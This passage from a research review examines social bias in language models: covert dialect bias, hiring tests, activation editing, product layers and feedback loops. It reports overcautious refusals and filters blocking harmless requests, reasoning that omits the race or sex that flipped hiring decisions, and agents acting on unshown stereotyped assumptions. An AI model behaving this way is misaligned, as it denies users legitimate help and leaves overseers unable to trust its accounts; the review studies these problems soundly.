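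The best-known evidence of covert bias is in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). They tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 2,019 tweets in African American Language and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". They also ran the test on unmatched tweets, because people who speak different dialects often talk about different things too.

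The prompts never mentioned race, yet the adjectives that the models linked to African American Language were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. In invented trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American Language and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively. No court works like this, so the rates themselves mean little, but the gaps show that dialect alone can change a model's decision. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

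To see what human feedback does, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| Average rating of the adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

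The gap between the two rows grew from 1.37 to 2.08. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface, and the table supports that. It doesn't show that feedback makes covert bias worse, since the small change in the second row was not statistically significant. The two models also differed in more than human feedback, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the cause than testing one model before and after feedback would.

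Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split without using dialect. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. On one of them, it correctly answered that there was not enough information for 98% of the ambiguous questions. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models a test adapted from psychology, in which the model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups. Their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, sets out the score. For school subjects, it is:

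bias = (share of the girl's subjects that are humanities) + (share of the boy's subjects that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In one response, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to a girl and seven to a boy. Five of the girl's were humanities and five of the boy's were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When GPT-4 had to assign pleasant and unpleasant words to "white" and "black", it scored 1.

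Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across the eight models. A second test asked the models to choose between two people, such as deciding which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. This test also found bias on 19 stereotypes, but the effects were weaker. The models refused 20% of these choices but none of the word lists in the first test, presumably because a word list doesn't resemble the requests that safety training teaches a model to decline.

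The word test probably exaggerates the problem. It forces a choice, so a model cannot answer that school subjects have nothing to do with sex. The racial results were strongest for the word "black" and weaker for African names, so some of the association may be with the colour. The choices between people are better evidence of possible harm.

These models are now outdated, and retests published in 2026 had mixed results. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. All three rated the tweets in African American Language worse on almost every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. The gaps generally widened when the models were shown both tweets together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, which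 matters for hiring because employers compare applicants.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The two results may be compatible. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as people, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a piece of writing. Developers have probably put more effort into preventing insults to African Americans than insults to a dialect.

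Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Saying "I'm Black" in the prompt led to more refusals, while phrasing the instruction in dialect cut refusals to almost none and produced more negative content. Their dialect prompts were artificial, but the pattern fits safety training that teaches models to react to particular words. None of these retests covers the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much covert dialect bias those models have.

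A model's written reasoning also does not reliably reveal covert bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined 63 CVs for which changing the applicant's apparent race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decision. The model's reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases.

### Does the bias come from pre-training or post-training?

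In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separate the effects of pre-training and later training well, but they mostly study cognitive rather than social biases. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two pre-trained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own set of example answers and, separately, on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. Models trained on the same examples should show similar biases if the examples cause them, while models with the same pre-training should if pre-training is the cause.

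The study measured 32 biases in each model and calculated how tightly the models grouped, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by pre-trained model scored 0.104 and grouping by example answers 0.028, against 0.014 for random groups. Pre-training clearly mattered more, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped heavily.

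The example answers also had large effects. After each model's original post-training, one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. Most of the retrained models kept the direction of their starting model's bias, even when trained on the other model's examples. Pre-training may therefore determine the direction of a model's bias, and later training how strongly it appears. Itzhak and colleagues swapped only example answers, so their result is little evidence about the effects of training on preference ratings.

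Two findings on social bias seem to conflict. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores barely changed during post-training. Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). The only model from 2023 favoured applicants with White-sounding names, while every later model showed either no significant gap or one favouring Black-sounding names.

Both findings can be true because the tests measure different behaviour. The stereotype tests compare the probabilities of prewritten sentences, while the hiring test records an assistant's yes-or-no decisions about applicants. Post-training directly changes how a model answers requests, so it could change many hiring decisions while hardly affecting which sentence is more probable.

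Yahia and colleagues followed the same models through training, whereas Gao and colleagues compared finished products released up to three years apart. Over that time, developers also changed their models' pre-training data, size and design. Gao and colleagues plausibly suggest that post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test any model with and without it. One model is also weak evidence of how a whole generation behaved.

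### Remedies and their costs

Fairness-directed fine-tuning trains a finished model on examples of equal treatment. Kondapally and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of tweets, one in standard English and one in dialect, they trained the model to give both the rating it had originally given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the dialect gap shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for others, including rudeness and aggression. When it rated both tweets together, the gap grew for eight traits. The paper's summaries are inconsistent about which traits improved, so I would trust only the broad result that training for equal scores in one format did not reliably carry over to another.

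In preference tuning, developers can reduce bias by changing the comparisons that the reward model learns from. In the earlier example, the warm letter won 60% of comparisons when the student was a woman. Suppose it wins 40% when the student is a man. The developer can copy every comparison, swap the student's sex in the copy and keep the rater's choice. If the original data has the same number of comparisons for each sex, the warm letter now wins 50% for both, and the difference in reward disappears. As with swapping words in a training corpus, this is much harder to do for dialect than for sex. Hofmann and colleagues note that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two varieties of English equally.

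Karvonen and Marks left the training alone and edited the model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it reads. They averaged the activations for texts about Black and White people, and took the difference between the averages as a "race direction". They did the same for sex. While the model reads a CV, the edit moves each activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

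v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is a direction of length 1, v·u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups average 4 and 2, then b is 3. An activation at 4.2 moves back by 1.2, and one at 1.9 moves forward by 1.1. Both end up at 3, so u no longer separates the groups.

Before the edit, realistic details such as a description of the employer's culture produced racial gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points in four open models, even though the prompts told them not to discriminate. The edit reduced the gaps to typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit that set the directions to zero left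 the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

This remedy has the strongest result of the three, but that result covers only differences between Black and White applicants and between men and women. The remedy also requires access to the model's internals, which the provider has but an employer renting a commercial model does not.

Any of these methods can overcorrect. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that the reward models that avoided stereotypes most strongly also preferred irrelevant answers to coherent stereotypical ones. A test that counts only stereotypes would score this preference as a success, so the paper recommends testing for coherence too. In hiring, the gaps that Karvonen and Marks removed had favoured Black and female applicants. Gao and colleagues found gaps of up to 3 percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names, larger than the 2.1-point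 gap in favour of White-sounding names in the 2023 model. They regard gaps in either direction as failures of equal treatment.

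## How prompts, user details and surrounding software add bias in use

People usually use a model through a product, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, that gives the model instructions and information the user never typed. These additions can make the same model behave fairly in one product and unfairly in another without retraining. The biased prompt in *Contaminated Collaboration* skewed the essays of a model that otherwise wrote nearly balanced ones.

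The software around a model can also correct its behavior. In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions in its own chat service. A company that builds on the same models with its own system prompt doesn't get that fix.

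### What a product adds to the model

Six kinds of addition matter most for bias. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Part | What goes in | What it changes | How bias could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the provider or deployer | Priorities, tone and refusals | "Look for young, energetic people" lowers older applicants' scores |
| Prompt rewriting | The user's request | The request that reaches the model | "A nurse" becomes "a young woman in scrubs" |
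| Retrieved documents | Files or web pages found by a search tool | The facts and examples the model works from | Past hires, nearly all men, become the model of a good candidate |
| Memory | A user's name, job and other details from earlier chats | Advice and level of detail | Two users get different career advice for the same question |
| Output filter | The finished answer | Whether the user sees it | Harmless answers that mention gay people disappear |
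| Agent tools | Access to websites, calendars and payment accounts | Actions as well as words | One user gets the slower, cheaper flight |

Retrieval can create a gap between groups before the model receives any input. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a search tool picks the 100 CVs closest to the job advert, 70 from men and 30 from women. The model then selects 20% of each group, which gives 14 men and 6 women. A test of the model alone would find equal selection rates, but the whole product selects 2.8% of the men and 1.2% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.43.

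Providers often test a model without the prompts, user details and software added in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, says the company runs its tests for harmful content without the product's other safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. This is sensible for finding weaknesses in a model, but a bias test run this way would miss a gap between groups caused by a filter. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for evaluating systems under different design decisions and inputs, with both providers and deployers gathering the information.

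### Prompt rewriting and the Gemini images

Image products can counter a model's bias by rewriting prompts. For example, if a user types "a doctor", the software might change this to "a South Asian woman working as a doctor" before sending it to the image model. OpenAI added a step to DALL·E 2 to make its images of people more diverse, which applied when a prompt described a person without giving their race or gender.

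Automatic prompt rewriting can work well on a simple prompt. In Ding and colleagues' test, 90.7% of the doctors Stable Diffusion XL generated were male. If a rewriter specified men and women equally often and the model always complied, the share would fall to 50%. If the rewriter acted on only half the prompts, it would fall to about 70%. The model itself would be no less biased, and another product using it without the rewriter would still produce 90.7%.

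Google's Gemini chatbot produced inaccurate images because a diversity measure applied too broadly. In early February 2024, Google added a feature that generated pictures of people using the Imagen 2 image model. Users soon posted pictures that put people of the wrong race into historical scenes. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as Gemini's apparent refusal to generate images of white people. On 22 February, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke". Google had paused the feature by then, and SiliconANGLE covered its apology the next day in *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

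In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not rule out further embarrassing results.

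Raghavan did not say whether the "tuning" meant further training, hidden prompt rewriting or both, so the episode is weaker evidence about prompt rewriting than people often assume. He also did not say how many images were wrong, and the posted examples show that the failure happened but not how common it was.

A system should diversify the people it depicts only when the prompt leaves open who should appear. Raghavan similarly says that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical or cultural setting, should produce what it describes. For German soldiers in 1943, accuracy and fair portrayal do not really conflict, because pictures of a racially mixed army are false and also hide the racism of the regime it fought for.

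The conflict is real for prompts such as "an American nurse", which leave open who should appear. Equal numbers of men and women would suit a recruitment leaflet but not a guide to the profession as it is. The software usually can't tell which purpose the user has, and Google's distinction between open and specific prompts doesn't help it find out. It would be better to show users the rewritten prompt and let them change it. They could then see the choice the company had made for them, though the default still wouldn't be neutral.

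### What a chatbot does with a name

Chatbots also receive information about the user. ChatGPT, for example, can store a user's name in its Memory feature and use it in later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether a user's name changed ChatGPT's answers. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

This OpenAI study used 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users and two public sets of chats. The researchers gave six models the same opening message with different names attached, such as Ashley or Brian. A second language model then compared pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes. In early trials, the researchers included which group received each answer, and the grading model labeled almost any difference a stereotype. They then withheld the groups and had the model predict which answer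 would stereotypically go to which group.

Chatbots vary their answers even when nothing in the input changes, so some pairs look stereotyped by chance. The study allowed for this by subtracting the pairs that ran the other way:

net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

One test prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If men and women each got the education answer half the time, 25% of pairs would match the stereotype and 25% would reverse it, for a net rate of zero. If women got it 60% of the time and men 40%, the stereotyped share would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and the reversed share 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net rate would be 20%, the same as the gap between how often women and men got the education answer.

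The rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across ordinary prompts and highest in open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on all tasks. Answers to men and women did not differ significantly in accuracy or clarity. Racial stereotypes generally scored lower than gender ones, with exceptions such as recommending Asian restaurants to people with Asian-sounding names. The racial results are less reliable because the grading model's ratings matched human ratings less closely on race.

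These numbers are reassuring about names, though a rate below one in a thousand can still affect many people when hundreds of millions use the product. Eloundou and colleagues got very similar results when they put the name in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves, instead of in Memory. But such a profile can also reveal religion, age or disability, which the study did not test. The study also looked only at replies to a user's first message and kept that message the same for every name, so it could not detect bias triggered by how members of different groups write or what they ask about.

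OpenAI has since turned the study into a routine test. It uses more than 600 difficult prompts that produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini, and compares answers to male and female names. OpenAI divides the result by ten, since it considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | Published score | Score on the difficult prompts |
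|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0093 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.0072 | 0.072 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.0101 | 0.101 |

The newest model's score is 40% higher than its predecessor's, but the margins of error overlap, so the result neither shows that bias rose nor rules it out. The scores also cannot be compared with the 0.1% from 2024, because the prompts are different and dividing by ten is only a rough correction. Because OpenAI chose prompts on which an old model did badly, the test is better at catching the return of old problems than at finding new ones.

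OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6 in July 2026. In August, updated versions of that model replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The report on the updated versions, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no bias section, though OpenAI may have tested them without publishing the result.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like its earlier models on bias and integrity. It based this partly on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, whose questions name the group a person belongs to. The results therefore provide little evidence about how Claude uses a name or other personal details in its memory.

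### Agents that act on assumptions

An agent is a system in which a model carries out tasks for someone, such as booking travel, buying goods or sending messages. Some products now do this continuously, using stored information about the user. Users can see a chatbot's stereotyped suggestion and ignore it, but they may not notice when an agent makes a choice for them based on a stereotype. For example, an agent may book a flight with two stops, on the assumption that the user would rather save money than time, without showing them the direct flight.

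*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined such assumptions in everyday decisions. The researchers took 268 activities from a US government time-use survey and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, for a total of 804 pairs. GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario for each pair with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then made the choice while playing 20 characters from each group. The researchers measured the gap in how often an option was chosen between the group that chose it most and the group that chose it least.

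Statistically significant gaps appeared in 506 scenarios, covering all 17 of the survey's categories. In one, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters filled in the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as online booking, 39.9% of the time across 20 scenarios, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy. In almost half the scenarios, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice.

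The researchers were looking for gaps and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it didn't produce one, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how often everyday decisions are biased. With four attempts at the usual 5% threshold, a pairing with no real gap has about a 19% chance of appearing to have one. Chance could therefore produce roughly 150 cases from 804 pairings, far fewer than the 506 they found. Two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, also reproduced the order of the groups in more than 92% of the 306 rerun scenarios.

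That agreement means less because the other models played the same characters. A language model had written the characters' backgrounds and preferences, so part of the stereotype may lie in those descriptions. The test also differs from real use. Asking a model to act like a Native American man invites it to generalise about Native Americans, which an agent has no need to do when booking a doctor's appointment for him. The atlas is therefore good evidence that these assumptions are present in models, but weak evidence of how often commercial agents act on them.

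If agents acted on stereotypes about their users, the harm could accumulate. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. It might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. Each choice is reasonable, but together they leave the user with fewer records if something goes wrong.

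The researchers also asked 500 Americans to choose which cases most needed review, and collected 8,010 choices. Participants gave priority to cases where the stakes were high or where all members of a group behaved alike. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. Some participants dismissed stereotypes because they found them realistic. In one scenario, female characters were more likely to sound an alarm when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it fitted. A company that relies on users to report bias will probably miss the stereotypes that its users share.

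### Fairness instructions

The easiest remedy is for the deployer to tell the model not to discriminate, which takes minutes and requires no access to the model's internals. But Karvonen and Marks still measured racial gaps when they used such instructions. They reduced the gaps by editing the models' activations.

Specific instructions are more promising than general ones. "Give one point for the licence and one for each year of experience, up to five" leaves much less room for an impression based on a name than "Treat everyone equally", which doesn't define a good applicant. This fits the ChatGPT study, where open-ended tasks produced the most stereotypes, although it did not test such instructions. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In the "ECE" example, asking for "some" projects instead of "5" removed the difference between the two names. A deployer should therefore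 test an instruction with many versions of a request before relying on it.

### Removing names

Deleting names from CVs, or turning off a chatbot's memory, prevents the model from reacting to a stored name. Other details, known as proxies, can still reveal a person's group. In a hypothetical town, 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 150 of them live in one postcode area with 100 applicants from outside the minority. An applicant from that area has a 60% chance of belonging to the minority, compared with about 7% for one from elsewhere. If the CV also mentions a club that is ten times as common among the minority, the 60% chance rises to about 94%, assuming that club membership doesn't otherwise depend on where people live.

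A model can disadvantage an ethnic minority without using applicants' names or working out their ethnicity. Suppose 75% of minority applicants and 12.5% of other applicants live in one area. If the model passes 20% of applicants from that area and 40% of those from elsewhere, it passes 25% of minority applicants and 37.5% of everyone else, an impact ratio of 0.67.

Removing every proxy would also remove useful information. A postcode may show whether someone can get to an early shift, and running a club may be evidence of leadership. Employers can reasonably delete names and addresses that they don't need for scoring, but they should still compare the results by group. Someone has to keep the group data for this comparison, stored separately where the model has no access to it. Deleting the data altogether may make discrimination harder to detect.

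### Refusals and filters

Developers can also stop a system from discussing a sensitive subject, or block answers that a filter flags as offensive. These restrictions prevent some abuse, but they can make the product worse for the people they are supposed to protect. A model that won't discuss race may refuse to explain how a rash looks on dark skin. The extra refusals that Haq and Saldías saw after "I'm Black" are another example.

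Because abuse is uncommon, even a fairly accurate filter can block more harmless requests than abusive ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests that mention disabled people were abusive, a filter that caught 90% of the abuse and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest would stop 90 abusive requests and 495 harmless ones. About 85% of the blocked requests would be harmless, and many of those would probably come from disabled people and their families.

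Developers need to measure needless refusals as well as stereotypes. China's technical standard also limits these refusals. Anthropic reports very low rates of needless refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. But an overall rate can hide a problem for one group. If 2% of harmless requests mention a particular group, and the model refuses 20% of those but only 1% of the others, the overall refusal rate is about 1.4%.

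## How biased output influences people and later models

Biased output can affect people who never typed a prompt. A generated picture of a doctor may appear in a leaflet, a CV score may determine who gets an interview, and either may end up in the training data for another model. Whether AI "amplifies" bias in this process, as researchers often say, depends on what they compare the output with.

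### Amplified compared with what?

Output amplifies an imbalance if the imbalance is larger in the output than in a stated baseline. Suppose women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation but make up 15% of the people in a model's images of it. Their share is 25 percentage points below the baseline, or 0.375 times as large. Men's share is 85% instead of 60%, which is only 1.42 times as large, so quoting just one of these ratios can make the same images look very biased or only mildly so. A different baseline can change the verdict altogether:

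| Invented baseline | Women in the baseline | Women in the images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now in the job | 40% | 15% | Amplified |
| People who entered it this year | 55% | 15% | Reversed |
| Photos in the training data | 15% | 15% | Reproduced |
| Results of an image search | 10% | 15% | Reduced |

Comparing a model's output with its training data separates the bias it added from the bias it learned. Thaler and colleagues found an even lower share of women in OLMo 7B's output than in its training corpus, so by this test the model amplified bias. A gap between a model's images and the actual workforce, however, could come entirely from the web data it was trained on. People who see the images get the same false impression whatever the cause, so the workforce is the better baseline for judging harm, while the training data is better for deciding what to fix.

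Measuring bias in generated text also requires a baseline. In *Bias of AI-generated content*, Fang, Che and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models headlines from The New York Times and Reuters and compared the resulting articles with the originals. If the original articles mostly quoted men, a model that did the same would look unbiased on this measure.

### Age and gender online

The largest of these measurements concerns age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube with the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Women appeared younger than men in every collection. Among celebrities, whose ages are public, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on the film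 database IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

The comparison with the census is coarse because the census figures broke down age by gender only for whole industries. Even so, women in sales were older than men in every census year examined, while Google's images showed the opposite.

Most of this material is probably human-made, but models train on material like it. To test a model directly, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience.

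ChatGPT then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, but each year of age raised men's scores only about 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years that difference adds up to 1.2 points, which would matter mainly when an employer ranks many similar applicants. Young women scored higher than young men. ChatGPT had also written the CVs, so part of the gap between men's and women's scores may come from the different careers it invented for them.

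### How people pick up a model's bias

Pictures can shift people's beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to find images on Google and upload them. Some searched for occupations and others for unrelated things such as apples. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so some of that gap probably reflects what they already believed. Compared with the group that searched for unrelated things, the estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man.

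In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether AI-generated images influence people's judgements. They asked Stable Diffusion for images of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all ethnicities hold 44.3% of these jobs. Participants saw photos of six people of different sexes and ethnicities and picked the most likely financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect is modest, and it is unknown how long it lasts.

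In another of their experiments, a bias passed from people to a model and back to people. Participants glimpsed sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time. A new group of 50 people then gave their answers before seeing the classifier's. Their rate of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% at the start to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

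The classifier exaggerated the bias because doing so made it more accurate on inconsistent data. Suppose the labels are random, with 53% "sad". A classifier that guesses "sad" 53% of the time matches 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of them, while one that always guesses "sad" matches 53%. When Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on such labels, it answered "sad" every time. With accurate labels and the same slight bias toward "sad", the bias stayed at three percentage points. Generative models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can preserve a 53–47 split. A model set to give only its most probable answer would exaggerate the bias in the same way.

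The bias did not grow when people learned from other people rather than the classifier. In a separate task, an accurate algorithm improved people's estimates of the direction of moving dots. Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they ran the loop only once, without training another classifier on the second group's answers. That group also ended up less biased than the classifier. The experiment is good evidence that people absorb part of a model's bias, but not that the bias keeps growing.

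People followed biased advice much more closely in a hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), *No Thoughts Just AI*. The 528 participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for interview. Two of the applicants were White and equally qualified with two who were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The advice was simulated, with the moderate levels of bias taken from tests of real language models. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

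| Advice | Advice favouring White applicants | Decisions favouring White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Always for White applicants | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately biased against White applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Always against White applicants | 0% | 9.3% |

These percentages make the effect on applicants look larger than it was. Anyone choosing three of the four qualified people had to take two from one group and one from the other. If 90.4% of decisions favour White applicants, 95.2% of the White applicants and 54.8% of the others get an interview, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58. With moderately biased advice, the ratio is 0.71.

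Participants also had little reason to reject the advice, because the candidates were equally qualified. The study is convincing evidence that people let a biased tool decide between equal candidates, but weaker evidence of what a recruiter would do if the tool marked down someone who was clearly the best applicant.

### One screener at many employers

Bias can also spread without changing anyone's beliefs, when many employers use the same screening tool. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the result outcome homogenisation. In the extreme case, some applicants get interviews everywhere and the rest get none.

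Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five employers, each of which rejects 40% of them. If the employers screen independently, each applicant has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of being rejected by all five, so about 10 people get no interview. If all five use the same screener with the same criteria, 400 people get none. The average applicant receives two rejections in both cases.

Suppose five employers screen the same applicants, and each rejects 50% of a minority group and 40% of everyone else. If their screeners are independent, 3.1% of the minority group and 1.0% of the others are rejected by all five. If the employers share one screener, those figures rise to 50% and 40%. The impact ratio at each employer is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 in both cases, so an audit of one employer cannot reveal the difference.

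Screening decisions may not be independent even when the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the five screeners made the same decision on half the applicants and judged the rest independently, about 205 of the 1,000 applicants would still be rejected by all five.

Employers have little reason to worry about this. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that choose between a shared algorithm and their own less accurate judgement. A firm that cares only about its own vacancies will prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate, even if rivals use it too.

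*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied job applications screened by pymetrics, a vendor that assesses people through games. Different companies shared 42 of its models, but very few applicants applied to more than one employer using the same model. Among people who applied for four jobs screened by any pymetrics models, 10% failed all four. That figure is hard to interpret without the individual rejection rates, because four independent screeners that each rejected 56% of applicants would also produce it. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so their results carried over from one application to the next. These models score gameplay and do not generate text, so the data are only indirect evidence about language models.

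*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, sharing a screener changes who ends up jobless but not how many people do. This is a good reply to the claim that shared screeners create unemployment, but a weaker reply to the complaint that one tool's mistake can get a person rejected by every employer that uses it. With independent screeners, an applicant whom one employer misjudges has a fresh chance at the next.

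### When output becomes training data

AI-generated material can enter training data by accident when developers crawl the web. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate there. Developers also deliberately use answers written by other models in post-training.

Whether bias then grows from one model to the next depends partly on how much human material remains. Consider an invented series of models, each of which generates women at three-quarters of their share in its training data. The first trains on human photos in which 40% of the people are women. Later models train either entirely on the previous model's images or on a mix of 20% generated images and 80% original photos:

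| Model | Women in output, only generated data | Women in output, mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Second | 22.5% | 28.5% |
| Third | 16.9% | 28.3% |
| Fourth | 12.7% | 28.2% |

Women gradually disappear from the images if the models train only on generated data, but their share soon levels off if the original photos are mixed in, because those photos keep counteracting the decline. If each model reproduced the proportions in its data exactly, the share would change only by chance. Chance can still remove a small group. If 1% of a model's images show a particular minority, a random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of including none of them.

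Simulations like this show what could happen under their assumptions, and real developers can change the outcome by filtering generated material or adding human data. To observe the effect in practice, someone would have to find a rise in bias between released models and trace it to generated data. Bias did not rise steadily across the four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested, since the newest produced the lowest share of men. This is only weak evidence against a feedback loop that increases bias, because the versions differed in other ways and the results do not show how many generated images each was trained on. European law also addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release.

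### Models that prefer text written by models

Recruiters discriminated by name and accent long before AI, but a preference for text written by a language model has no close human precedent. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of texts about the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a model. The models then chose which item to recommend. Because the generated text might simply be better, the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who had written what:

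| Item and author of the generated text | People chose the generated version | Models chose the generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

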